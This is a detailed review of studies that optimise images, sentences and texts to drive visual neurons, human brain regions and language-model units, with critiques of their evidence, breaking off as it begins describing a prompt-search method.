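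The mask greatly reduces the amount of data needed to fit the model. One of AlexNet's middle layers has 384 channels at 13 by 13 positions, or 64,896 activations. Giving each activation its own weight would mean fitting 64,896 weights to the responses to a few hundred images. A mask and a list of channel weights need only 169 + 384 = 553. But this requires assuming that the neuron prefers the same mixture of features everywhere in its receptive field. The model cannot describe a cell that prefers an edge on the left and a dot on the right, unless the network has a channel for that combination.

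Bashivan and colleagues took their features from a network that had learned to classify photographs, so they had to fit only the mask and the weights to the neurons. Walker and Sinz trained the features on the neuronal responses as well. All the neurons shared three layers of features, but each had its own weights, which were applied to the features at a single position instead of through a mask. This was feasible because they recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice, using a microscope that detects a fluorescent signal of each cell's activity. Two small additional networks corrected the predictions for eye movements, since mice do not hold their gaze on a dot, and for running speed and pupil size, which track the animal's arousal.

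### Driving V4 sites past their natural maximum

Bashivan and colleagues recorded from electrode arrays left in the monkeys' brains, so they could test new images on the same V4 sites. Each site probably combined the spikes of several neurons. The reference set was 640 naturalistic images of computer-rendered objects against natural backgrounds. The monkeys saw all 640, so the group measured each site's natural maximum directly. They chose the best image using some trials and scored it on others.

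By this standard, the synthetic images drove 40 of 59 sites past their natural maximum, and the median gain was 39 per cent. The result meets several of the conditions for claiming that responses exceeded the natural range, because the group measured the responses, compared them with a maximum and guarded against selection bias.

The weak point is the size of the reference set. If a V4 site's natural maximum grew with the number of images in the same proportion as that of CaffeNet's goldfish unit, going from 640 images to 64,000 would raise it by rather more than a third, nearly as much as the median gain. The analogy probably exaggerates the problem, because goldfish are rare in a random sample of photographs, while the curves and textures that V4 sites prefer occur in most of them. A neuron's firing also levels off, unlike the goldfish unit's activation. Still, "beyond the natural range"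 here means beyond the highest response to 640 images, and at some of the 40 sites the response to the designed images might not exceed the natural maximum from a much larger set.

The 19 failures may have occurred because the model was poor for those sites, the search stopped too early, or the best natural image already drove the site close to its maximum rate.

Earlier research on V4 had used simple curved shapes as effective stimuli, so the group also showed the monkeys 370 of these for comparison. The synthetic images produced stronger responses.

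The group could not show the monkeys every possible alternative image, so for some it used the fitted model to predict how the sites would respond. These simulated controls also favoured the synthetic images, but they are much weaker evidence than recordings. The search had made each synthetic image by raising the output of that same model, which put any image it had not optimised at a disadvantage. A simulated control can show that the search worked on the model, but not that the site would have responded more strongly to the synthetic image than to an alternative the monkey never saw.

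### Activating one site and silencing the rest

Bashivan and colleagues also attempted the harder task of making one V4 site fire strongly while keeping the other recorded sites as quiet as possible. On their measure of how far the target site stood out, the synthetic images did 57 per cent better than natural images.

If the predictions are linear in the features, the goal has a simple form. Let *w*ₜ be the target's list of weights, covering both its mask and its channels, and let *w̄* be the average list for the other sites. The target's predicted response minus the average of the others, leaving out the constants, is

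*w*ₜ·*φ*(*x*) − *w̄*·*φ*(*x*) = (*w*ₜ − *w̄*)·*φ*(*x*)

The best image for driving one site without its neighbours exaggerates whatever distinguishes the target from them and leaves out features that drive them all, even if the target responds to those features strongly. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed the same rule for animals that have learned to tell two stimuli apart. The target will therefore usually fire less than it would for an image designed only to maximise its response. If two sites have nearly the same weights in the model, it is almost impossible to design an image that drives one without the other.

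When sites have receptive fields in different places, the experimenter can easily activate one alone by putting a pattern where only that site responds. Bashivan and colleagues report that their method worked even for sites with overlapping receptive fields, where the pattern itself, rather than its position, has to single out the target. They describe the control as unprecedented but "not yet perfect".

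In this experiment, responses can also go beyond the natural range when each site stays within its usual range but the sites together reach a combination that no reference image produced. A natural image that excites one V4 site tends to excite others with similar preferences, so combinations with a single active site are probably rare in normal vision. Showing that a combination is outside the natural range takes more reference images than showing it for a single site's response, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of sites.

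### Most exciting inputs in mouse V1

V1 was a demanding test of the method because neuroscientists already had a standard account of what its cells prefer. On this account, the best stimulus is a Gabor pattern, a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Walker and Sinz showed each mouse 5,000 different photographs once and another 100 ten times each. The network they fitted to these responses reached 77.8 per cent of the maximum accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

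The MEIs looked different from Gabor patterns, and many had sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular textures of dots. For a given neuron, searches from different random starting images led to the same MEI, as did models fitted to recordings from different days.

Over the following days, the mice saw each of these images 20 times. Walker and Sinz compared each neuron's MEI with four other images. The first was the image that a purely linear model predicted to be best, which they call the linear receptive field. The others were the best Gabor pattern, the best natural patch cut to the shape of the MEI, and the whole photograph from which that patch came.

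| Rival to the MEI | Neurons tested | Stronger response to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the MEI | Significantly stronger to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with linear receptive fields used all five mice. The other three comparisons used the same 150 neurons in a single mouse, so they don't show how much the result varies between mice.

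At a 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone should produce about four significant results in each direction among 150 neurons that respond equally to both images, and about 19 among 750. Chance could therefore account for the 10 neurons that favoured the linear receptive field and the 2 that favoured the Gabor pattern. The 11 that favoured a natural patch are more than chance would produce, so some neurons probably did respond more to a piece of a photograph than to the image designed for them. The average advantage of the MEIs over natural patches is well established, although for 87 of the 150 neurons the recordings did not show which of these images drove the stronger response.

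Between 206 and 346 neurons per mouse responded reliably and predictably enough to meet the group's criteria. From these, the group chose the 150 for which the full network outperformed the linear model by the largest margin. This selection favours the MEI over the linear receptive field, and probably over the Gabor pattern too, because both alternatives suit cells that the linear model describes well. Many V1 cells do prefer something other than a Gabor pattern, but they are probably less common than the figure of 131 out of 150 suggests.

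The natural patches raise a different problem. They were selected using the model's predictions, and the patch with the highest predicted response among 5,000 may not be the one that would have driven the neuron hardest. Bashivan and colleagues recorded the response to every reference image, which removed this uncertainty but limited them to 640 images. Selecting patches with a model allows a much larger reference set but may miss the best patch. An experimenter could reduce this risk by showing the mouse the top 20 or 50 candidates for each neuron instead of one.

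Natural patches often closely resembled the same neuron's MEI, although they came from a search of only 5,000 photographs. Walker and Sinz conclude that the features these neurons prefer are common in natural scenes. The gain over natural images in mouse V1 thus seems to come mostly from refining patterns that already occur in them. This fits the earlier argument that optimisation gains less where natural inputs already lie close to the peak.

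An MEI shows where a neuron's response peaks, but not how the response changes across other images. The neuron therefore need not fire in proportion to how well an image matches its MEI. Walker and Sinz tested whether it does by using each MEI as a linear filter to predict the neuron's responses to 100 photographs. The neurons' linear receptive fields predicted these responses better, even though the MEIs drove the neurons harder.

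### When predictions fail on designed images

Bashivan and colleagues' model accounted for 89 per cent of the explainable variance (the variation that comes from the images rather than from noise) in neural responses to natural images. It accounted for only 54 per cent for the synthetic images, which mattered most to the experiment.

Part of the fall could be due to a narrower spread of real responses to the synthetic images. Explained variance compares the model's errors with this spread, so errors of the same size lower it more when the responses differ less. This would explain the whole fall only if the spread were about half as wide for the synthetic images as for the natural ones. More likely, the errors grew because the search had moved to images unlike those used to fit the model.

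For example, suppose that a neuron's true response to an image *x* is *w*·*x*, but the fitted weights are *w* + *e*, where the error *e* is as long as *w* and at right angles to it. Among images of equal length, gradient ascent finds the one that points along *w* + *e*, halfway between the correct direction and the direction of the error. The predicted response to this image is √2, or about 1.41, times the strongest response that any image of that length can draw from the neuron. The true response is 1/√2, or about 0.71, times that maximum, so the prediction is twice the true response.

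A test on natural images may barely reveal such an error. If natural images vary a tenth as much along *e* as along *w*, the model's predictions for them have a correlation of 0.995 with the true responses. The search can go beyond natural images, and it moves along *e* as readily as along *w*. A model that is accurate on held-out photographs may therefore still be wrong about the images that a search produces.

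The illustration also shows how an inaccurate model can still succeed. The designed image produces 71 per cent of the neuron's maximum response, half of what the model predicted. In the earlier calculation with 100 dimensions, the best of 640 random images reached only about a third of the maximum. A model can therefore be badly wrong about the strength of a neuron's response and still yield an image that drives the neuron more strongly than any in the reference set. This probably happened at many of the V4 sites.

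The encoding model that Ponce and colleagues tested also overestimated the responses to the images it designed. In the mice, the correlation between predicted and measured responses to the MEIs averaged 0.68, which shows that the model ranked the images fairly well. However, a correlation cannot show whether predictions are too high overall, because it would still be 1 if every prediction were exactly twice the measured response.

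Several precautions reduce the problem. Walker and Sinz trained four networks from different random starting weights and followed the average of their gradients. Averaging cuts the influence of an error peculiar to one network to a quarter, but preserves preferences that all four learned from the neuron. They also blurred the image after each step and suppressed fine detail in the gradient, which kept the images closer to those the networks had been trained on. Experimenters can also have a model with a different design score the finished images before showing them to an animal. None of these precautions removes errors that all the models share because they were trained on the same recordings.

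The most direct remedy is to record the responses to the designed images, add them to the training data, fit the model again and repeat the search. Walker and Sinz did only one round, but they suggest that further rounds could test images close to the MEI. Each round would give the model data from the region where the previous search ended.

### MEIs for single neurons in V4

Each of Bashivan and colleagues' recording sites probably mixed signals from several neurons, so the complex patterns they found in V4 might have combined the preferences of different cells. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026) used thin probes with 32 contacts to separate the spikes of individual cells. They recorded more than 1,200 V4 neurons in two monkeys over 100 sessions. In each session a monkey saw at least 9,000 grey-scale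 photographs, for 120 milliseconds each.

They took their features from a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because a middle layer of this network predicted the neurons' responses best. The same kind of training had narrowed the gap between optimised images and photographs in Geirhos and colleagues' tests, so it may also make an encoding model harder to mislead. Across all the neurons, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average measured response was 0.43. This figure is not directly comparable with the 89 per cent for the earlier V4 model, because the 89 per cent allows for noise in the recordings.

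The computer produced 50 MEIs for each of the 889 neurons with a correlation above 0.3, starting each MEI from a different random image. Single neurons preferred patterns as complex as those at the earlier multi-neuron sites, so the complexity does not come from mixing signals from several cells. The patterns included fur-like textures, grids, curves and shapes resembling eyes. The MEIs for one neuron mostly showed the same feature at slightly different positions, sizes or angles.

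Willeke and colleagues tested MEIs on only a small share of these cells, and for the rest the MEI remains a prediction. In each of 24 sessions with one monkey, they recorded responses to photographs, fitted models, and showed the monkey the MEIs of the six best-predicted neurons, all on the same day. They could track 82 neurons from the first part of a session to the second, and kept the 55 that responded consistently to the same photographs in both.

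For each of the 55 neurons, the MEI was compared with seven natural crops, the ones that the model ranked highest among 5,000 photographs after matching size, position and contrast. The MEIs drew stronger responses on average, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. However, the statistical test appears to compare each MEI with the average of the seven crops, which is easier to beat than the best of them. The test is therefore better evidence that the MEIs were very effective images for these neurons than that they drove the neurons beyond their natural maximum.

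The group also report that the model predicted responses in the second part of the session as well as it predicted responses to whole photographs, with an average correlation of 0.61 for both. This may be compatible with the sharp fall that Bashivan and colleagues found. The monkey saw seven natural crops for every MEI in the second part, so the model could have been considerably less accurate for the MEIs without much effect on the overall correlation. The neurons were also the ones whose responses the model had predicted best.

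The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether V4 neurons with similar preferences lie close together. The probes entered the brain roughly at right angles to its surface, so each session sampled the layers beneath one spot. The researchers showed 25 people from their own laboratories two sets of nine MEIs, one from a single session and one from several sessions, and asked which set looked more alike. The observers picked the single-session set 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A computer analysis sorted the MEIs into 17 groups, many of which resembled the optimised images for units in the early layers of Inception V1.

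In an assessment published with the paper, the journal *eLife* called the evidence "generally solid" and asked for more controls to test why neighbouring neurons appear similar and how far the results depend on the choice of model. The choice of model matters for any use of MEIs as data, because when researchers compare hundreds of optimised images, an error that affects many of them in the same way can look like a property of the brain.

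### Retinal cells

The retina is a simpler system for examining the same methods. Its output neurons, the ganglion cells, send signals to the brain after only a few stages of processing. But Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, point out that models with a single linear filter fail on natural scenes, and that predicting responses to natural films seems to need networks of at least three layers.

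*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) describes a network fitted to the responses of 3,527 ganglion cells to natural films. The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.79 across cell types. A linear version of the model averaged 0.38. The most exciting inputs for these cells are short film clips, because the model accounts for changes over time. These clips suggested that one type of cell responds most strongly when green light dims while ultraviolet light brightens, and recordings confirmed this. A mouse sees this change when its gaze crosses the horizon from the ground to the sky.

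Gradient ascent depends on the model's gradient as well as its predictions. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this gradient directly. The researchers added faint random patterns to a photograph and recorded which ones made a ganglion cell fire more. The average of those patterns is a measured counterpart of the gradient, showing how the cell's response would change if each part of that photograph became slightly brighter or darker.

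The map changed with the photograph. A cell could respond to brightening in one image and to darkening in another. A linear model cannot reproduce this, because its gradient always points in the same direction, but a convolutional network fitted to the responses to separate, unaltered photographs predicted the shapes of the maps. This is encouraging for gradient ascent, since the model had learned the right direction of change without ever seeing the altered images. The test covers only the neighbourhood of real photographs, however. After many steps a search is far away from them, and an experimenter would have to repeat the measurement around the MEI itself to know whether the gradient is still right there. (In inferotemporal cortex, researchers have used models in a similar way to make small changes to natural photographs, an approach discussed later with its effects on perception.)

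A model that predicts a cell's responses may still work differently from the cell. Virgili and Marre give an example from the retina, where some ganglion cells fire when a flash is missing from a regular sequence. A deep network reproduced this response, and its internal structure suggested that the response came from several types of bipolar cell, an intermediate cell type, converging on one ganglion cell. Later experiments traced the timing of the response instead to an inhibitory cell whose connections weaken with use. In a search for an MEI, the wrong mechanism matters only if the search reaches images for which it would produce a different response from the real one, and tests on ordinary images do not reveal this problem.

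Virgili and Marre also note that complex models are harder to summarise. In a linear model, the preferred stimulus describes the cell completely, because changes at right angles to it have no effect on the response. A deep network may have no such short description, in which case a single best image leaves out most of what the cell does.

### Models that predict new kinds of stimuli

A model trained on more varied data should have to extrapolate less. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues described a much larger model in *Nature*, which they trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural videos. They could adapt it to a new mouse with relatively little further data. It also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns.

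Predicting responses to moving dots is a stricter test than predicting responses to held-out photographs, since moving dots look nothing like a natural scene. But nobody chose the dots because the model scored them highly, whereas a search for an MEI selects for the model's remaining errors. Success on new kinds of stimuli makes it more likely that an MEI will work and saves recording time when an experimenter studies a new animal, but it does not replace the final recording.

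## Stimuli chosen or generated to drive regions of the human brain

Researchers usually search offline for stimuli that drive a region of the human brain. The fMRI signal is noisy and takes seconds to peak, so it gives slow feedback for a closed loop. Instead, they search with an encoding model, as in the V4 and mouse experiments, fitted to earlier scans, and then scan people again to test the stimuli. Several studies stop before this second scan, so they report only predicted responses.

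The target also differs from those in the animal experiments, because a region's response averages over many neurons with different preferences. The best stimulus for the region is therefore a compromise between those preferences. If the region specialises in something as common as faces, an ordinary photograph may already come close to that compromise.

### Sentences for the language network

The language network is a group of regions, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond much more to language than to other input. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues looked for sentences that activate this network strongly. They first scanned five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences from existing texts. They averaged the responses across the network and the five readers, then fitted an encoding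 model to predict this average from features of GPT2-XL, an early large language model. On sentences left out of the fitting, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.38, while noise limited the achievable correlation to an estimated 0.56.

The model then scored about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. The group chose the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new people read both sets, mixed with the original 1,000. On average, the network responded 85.7 per cent more strongly to the high-scoring sentences than to the original ones, and 97.5 per cent less strongly to the low-scoring sentences.

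Four more people read many of the same sentences, this time in blocks that each contained only one kind. The high-scoring sentences again produced the largest response and the low-scoring ones the smallest, but the high-scoring sentences raised the response by only 12.9 per cent relative to ordinary sentences, while the low-scoring ones reduced it by 56.6 per cent. When the response to ordinary sentences is small, a modest difference becomes a large percentage. On the standardised scale used for the statistics, the earlier 85.7 per cent was a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. With so few readers, individual differences may also have contributed to the gap between the two experiments.

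Neither figure shows a response beyond the natural range. The high-scoring sentences all came from existing text, so the responses to them are part of that range, and the baseline was an average, which is easy to exceed. The experiment shows that a model fitted to five people's scans can pick out, from a very large collection, sentences that strongly activate the same network in other people.

Tuckute and colleagues also made new sentences, which could in principle push the response further than existing ones. They started from random sentences and used the model's gradient to choose changes that would raise or lower the predicted response. In two people, the sentences altered to raise the response produced an average response 57 per cent above the baseline. This was a smaller gain than the 85.7 per cent for existing sentences, but that figure came from different readers. The sentences altered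 to lower the response did not lower it, probably because the changes often produced something like a list of words, which was absent from the model's training data. To test for a response beyond the natural range, the same people would have to read both the altered sentences and the strongest existing ones.

To find out what drives the network's response, the group had people rate the sentences on ten properties. The response depended mostly on how well formed a sentence was and on its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected its words are in context. This fits the chosen examples, many of which are odd or slightly broken but still recognisable as sentences.

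### Stories written for single voxels

A language model can also write the stimuli. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, began with scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories. They fitted an encoding model to every voxel and used it to score a large catalogue of one- to three-word phrases. A language model summarised each voxel's highest-scoring phrases in a short description, such as "food preparation", and then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's description.

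The group tested 17 well-predicted voxels in each of three people. Of these 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraph written for them than to the other paragraphs, and the average gain across all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations. The group estimated that the largest achievable gain for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations. Comparing paragraphs written for different voxels tests whether each description is right. It does not show whether a generated paragraph drove a voxel more strongly than the most effective passages in the 20 hours of ordinary stories.

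The method also separated regions with similar preferences. At first, three areas that respond to places each responded to paragraphs designed for the other two. Antonello and colleagues then looked for descriptions that would activate only one area. Location names worked for the retrosplenial cortex and, surprisingly, unappetising foods worked for the parahippocampal place area. The best candidate for the occipital place area, spatial positions and directions, still activated all three. Because the stories separated topics that usually occur together, such as place names and directions, they may have produced unusual combinations of activity across the regions.

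### Screening millions of images for face, body and place areas

In the visual cortex, the fusiform face area (FFA) responds most to faces, the extrastriate body area (EBA) to bodies and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to places, at least among the images researchers have tried. An untested image of another kind might evoke a stronger response. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) used encoding models to look for one.

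Four people each spent about ten hours in a scanner, viewing 185 natural images at least 20 times each. Encoding models built on ResNet-50 then predicted another person's responses to new images with an average correlation of 0.82. Professors who had published extensively on the regions studied averaged 0.77 on the same task. The gap was wider among images of a single category, where the correlation was 0.39 for the models and 0.23 for the professors.

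The models predicted each region's response to nearly 3.5 million photographs. For each region, the 5,000 photographs with the highest predicted responses all belonged to the expected category. The group also used a generator to make images with even higher predicted responses, and these too were recognisable as faces, bodies or places. To check that the method could have given a different answer, they applied it to units in AlexNet that had seemed to prefer faces in a short test. For those units, 85 per cent of the top images were not faces.

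Ratan Murty and colleagues did not scan anyone viewing the generated images or the photographs picked by the screening, so their work did not measure whether optimised images drive these regions more strongly than natural ones. They would have scanned people again if the search had turned up, for example, a strong non-face candidate for the FFA. A new scan could have shown that the model scored such an image too high, but an unusual image that drives the FFA strongly and was scored too low would never have reached the scanner. This risk is greatest for images unlike the 185 used to fit the models, and the group doubt that their models would work for line drawings or symbols.

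*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained to predict the responses of category-selective areas mostly kept each area's preference, even when their training images contained no example of the preferred category. This is a reason to take such misses seriously, because it suggests that the areas respond to general structural properties that images of other things might share.

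### Generated images against the best photographs

A fairer comparison of photographs and generated images requires showing both in the same scanning session. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, made this comparison for the first of the two fusiform face areas (FFA1), the EBA and the first visual word form area (VWFA1), which responds to written words. They built their encoding models from public scans of eight people, each of whom had seen about 10,000 photographs. For each region, they selected the 40 photographs with the highest predicted responses from a set of 72,000, and generated 40 images to maximise the predicted response. They also prepared photographs and generated images with average predicted responses.

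Six new people saw all of these images. In every target region, the images chosen or generated for a high response drew more activity than the average ones, whether natural or generated. The difference was larger in people whose responses the model predicted better. The table compares the generated images with the best photographs, both in the target regions and in other regions that prefer the same category.

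| Region | Prefers | A target of the search? | Stronger average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA1 | Faces | Yes | No significant difference |
| EBA | Bodies | Yes | No significant difference |
| VWFA1 | Words | Yes | Photographs |
| Anterior temporal face area | Faces | No | Generated images |
| Fusiform body area 1 | Bodies | No | Generated images |
| Medial temporal face area | Faces | No | Photographs |
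| VWFA2 | Words | No | Photographs |

The generated images did not drive any region they were designed for more strongly than the photographs did. In the word area, this was probably because the generator could not produce words. It instead produced speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible markings, while the photographs included road signs.

The generated images' two wins are less impressive than they look, because the photographs they beat were chosen for other regions. The photographs chosen for FFA1 did not activate the anterior temporal face area significantly more than average photographs did, and those chosen for EBA did not activate fusiform body area 1 significantly more either. A proper test would use photographs chosen for the anterior temporal face area itself.

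In a second session, Gu and colleagues fitted a model to each person's responses and used it to generate images and choose photographs for that person's FFA1. In FFA1, the personalised generated images did no better than the group's generated images or the personalised photographs. The anterior temporal face area again responded more to the generated images than to the photographs, so the effect is repeatable in these six people. However, the photographs had again been chosen for FFA1 rather than for that area.

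The group suggest that photographs do well because these regions specialise in things that often appear in photographs. Generated images might have a greater advantage for an arbitrary set of voxels that responds most to something no one has photographed, such as a zebra riding a bicycle.

### Images made without a generator

A generator trained on photographs tends to limit a search to realistic pictures, which may be why the generated images did not do better. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used no generator in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They ran natural film clips through Inception V3, an image-classifying network, and reduced the activations from layers throughout the network to about 78,000 features per frame. They then fitted a linear model that gave each voxel a weight for every feature.

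These weights act as one more layer on top of the network, so the program can follow the gradient from a voxel back to the image, as it would for any other unit. To target a region, it averages the predictions for the region's voxels. Each search started from random noise and took 2,500 steps, using Fourier parameterisation and random shifts to limit fine-grained noise. Without a generator, researchers can also use almost any vision network, including those not designed to produce images.

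Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five regions and scanned two people looking at them. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those for any other region. If the regions responded equally to all five kinds, four or more matches would occur by chance in only about one person in 150. Many of the individual differences were small, however, and they were statistically significant for three regions in the first person and only for the FFA in the second. Images based on the average predictions for four people also worked in four other people, with significant differences in the FFA, the EBA and V3, an early visual area.

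The experiment shows that these unrealistic images activate the intended regions, but not whether they do so more strongly than natural images, because the comparison included no photographs. A face area should respond more to a face-like pattern than to a scene-like one, but it would also respond more to an ordinary photograph of a face.

### Raising activity in the amygdala

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory as Gu, originally reported only predictions, all for visual regions. A revised version from November 2026 adds scans of six new people, targeting the amygdala. This structure deep in the temporal lobe is involved in emotion and is not primarily a visual area.

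NeuroVolve optimises a picture's embedding rather than its pixels or the generator's noise. The embedding, 16 lists of 768 numbers, comes from a network trained on images and text, and an encoding model predicts the brain's response from it. Gradient steps change the embedding to raise the predicted response, and a diffusion generator turns the result into a picture. For the amygdala, a second encoding model that had played no part in the search scored the finished pictures, so they were less likely to score well because of an error specific to the first model. The two models could still share errors because both had learned from the same eight people's scans.

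From 72,000 photographs, Chen and colleagues selected the 65 with the highest predicted amygdala response, the 65 with the lowest and the 65 closest to zero. They used the near-zero photographs as starting points for 65 images designed to raise the response and 65 designed to lower it. Most of the images designed to raise the response showed faces with strong expressions, often with open mouths and visible teeth, while those designed to lower it showed mainly buildings and vehicles.

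The images designed to raise the response clearly activated the amygdala more than the photographs they started from. They did not differ significantly from the best photographs (*p* = 0.87), whose advantage over the near-zero photographs was, if anything, slightly larger. The images designed to lower the response activated the amygdala less than the near-zero photographs on average, but not significantly. The search could thus turn a neutral picture into one about as effective as the best of 72,000, but there was no evidence that it could produce a more effective one.

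Two choices may have limited the effect of the generated images. The models averaged the responses of eight other people, so they could not account for individual preferences. The group also stopped each search at 95 per cent of its largest predicted change, because later images tended to look alike. Stopping early can explain only a small loss, unless the predictions near the end of the search were badly wrong.

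In the same scans, V4 and some neighbouring visual areas responded more to generated images than to photographs, whether the images were designed to raise or lower the amygdala's response. The researchers suspect that the generated images' bright colours and textures caused this. An experiment that used this generator to target V4 could therefore find that generated images outperform photographs largely for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. Generated images predicted to produce an average response, like those Gu and colleagues used, help to control for this.

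### What an EEG-guided loop measured

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It locates activity poorly but follows it within milliseconds, so it suits a closed loop better than fMRI does. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, built such a loop, but its goal was to reproduce a response and not to maximise one. Let *x* be the EEG response to an image and *f*(*x*) a list of features computed from it. The search looks for the image with the highest

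cos(*f*(*x*), *y*) = *f*(*x*)·*y* / (|*f*(*x*)| |*y*|)

where *y* is the list of features of the target response. This score depends on the pattern of the features and not on their overall size. Doubling every feature leaves it unchanged, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the new pattern matches the target. If the target is the response to a natural image, a perfect search ends with a pattern that a natural image already produces.

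Most of the results come from simulations in which a network predicted the EEG responses and no person took part. In one set, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 at the best step. In the live test, ten people each memorised a target image and then looked at generated ones while their EEG guided the search. Their ratings of how closely the images resembled the target rose over ten rounds. Li and colleagues also found that the EEG score correlated with these ratings, but only after they excluded four of the ten people for poor recordings, and they documented no threshold for exclusion.

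A separate task aimed to make people feel more positive, and average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad (0) to happy (1). The ratings guided this search, without EEG. Neither live task tested whether a generated image can produce an unusually strong brain response.

### Predictions still waiting for a scan

The 2025 version of NeuroVolve reports higher predicted responses to its images than to natural images in its target regions, which include the FFA, PPA, EBA, V1 and V4. For the visual regions, this advantage still needs to be tested in a scanner, because measured responses to generated images were no higher than to natural images in the amygdala or, in Gu and colleagues' experiment, in FFA1 and the EBA.

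NeuroVolve can also aim at two regions at once. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their average predicted responses, the revised version activates both by maximising

½(*m*₁ + *m*₂) − ½|*m*₁ − *m*₂|

This expression equals the smaller of the two responses. With predictions of 3 and 1, it gives 2 − 1 = 1. The search therefore has to raise the weaker response and cannot succeed by driving only the easier region. To activate the first region and suppress the second, the program replaces *m*₂ with −*m*₂. Images optimised to activate the FFA and suppress the PPA showed faces on plain backgrounds, while those optimised to activate both V1 and the FFA showed crowds of faces with colourful, finely detailed patterns. The second encoding model also predicted changes in the intended directions, but nobody has scanned people looking at these images.

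The largest predicted gain is the fourfold one from the 2026 work on TRIBE v2, which takes its visual features from a network trained on video. The search used still images and covered seven visual areas. Its loss function, the quantity that a search tries to make as small as possible, was in essence

loss = −(*a* − *βā*)

where *a* is the predicted activity in the target area, *ā* is the general level of predicted activity elsewhere, and *β* was 1 in the main runs. The second term matters because an image can raise the predictions for many areas at once. When the search maximised the FFA alone, V4 and the motion area MT rose with it most.

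As with single V4 sites, making an image that singles out one area can reduce that area's response. The image made for V2, another early visual area, had a slightly higher predicted response in V1 (0.158) than the image made for V1 (0.155).

The search did not use a generator, which could have introduced faces itself, so the face-like features that appeared for the FFA had to come from TRIBE v2 and the video network it is built on. But without a generator, only the Fourier parameterisation and a restriction to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels kept the search close to natural images.

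The optimised image had a predicted FFA response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for one photograph of a face, 0.039 for one drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The fourfold figure therefore compares the optimised image with a single photograph. Some images of faces drive the FFA more than others, so the best of several thousand photographs would probably have scored closer to the optimised image.

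Patterns that exploit the model can also account for part of a high prediction. A colour version of the FFA image scored 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale one, but it had a pink and turquoise tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. A colour image has three times as many values to adjust, and the search used some of them to add adversarial texture, which raises the prediction without making the image more face-like. At full resolution, starting with a coarse image and adding detail in stages made the result more specific to the FFA, raising the predicted FFA response from 3.6 to 13.3 times the average for the other areas. This was apparently because the search settled on an overall structure before it could add fine texture.

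A real FFA may not respond to such texture at all. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) reports that encoding models fail more badly the further the test images are from the training images, and a search without a generator can move very far from those. TRIBE v2 had also learned from moving clips, whereas the search gave it a still image repeated as a video. The fourfold gain has therefore been measured in the model but not tested in people. Testing it would take one scanning session that mixed the greyscale and colour images with the face photographs that the model ranks highest.

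## Searching for text that activates a chosen part of a language model

A search can use a language model's exact activations and gradients, as it can with an image network. Text is harder to optimise than an image because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A search can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly in whichever direction raises the activation, but it can only change "cat" by replacing it with a different token.

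### From gradients to token swaps

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A program could adjust the embeddings smoothly, but the result would rarely match any real token, and moving to the nearest real tokens can lose much of the activation. Trying every possible text is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ prompts (input texts) of 12 tokens. Even testing every one-token change to a single 12-token prompt would take about 600,000 runs of the model.

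The usual compromise is to use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Let *g* be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing the token there, which has embedding *e*, with one that has embedding *e*′ should change the activation by about

(*e*′ − *e*)·*g*

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token at every position. Because the estimate treats a jump between tokens as a small step, it can be badly wrong, so the program runs the model on some of the shortlisted prompts to get their real activations. (Tuckute and colleagues also used gradients to choose changes to sentences for human readers.)

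A search that maximises activation alone tends to end in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore subtracted a penalty for unusual text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), gives a prompt *t* of *n* tokens the score

*L*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − *λH*(*t*), with *H*(*t*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *p*(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

where *a*(*t*) is the activation and *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token. *H* is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the tokens, so fluent text has a low value. The weight *λ* sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency. The best weight differs from unit to unit, so EPO uses several at once:

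1. The program starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of *λ* between 0.1 and 10.
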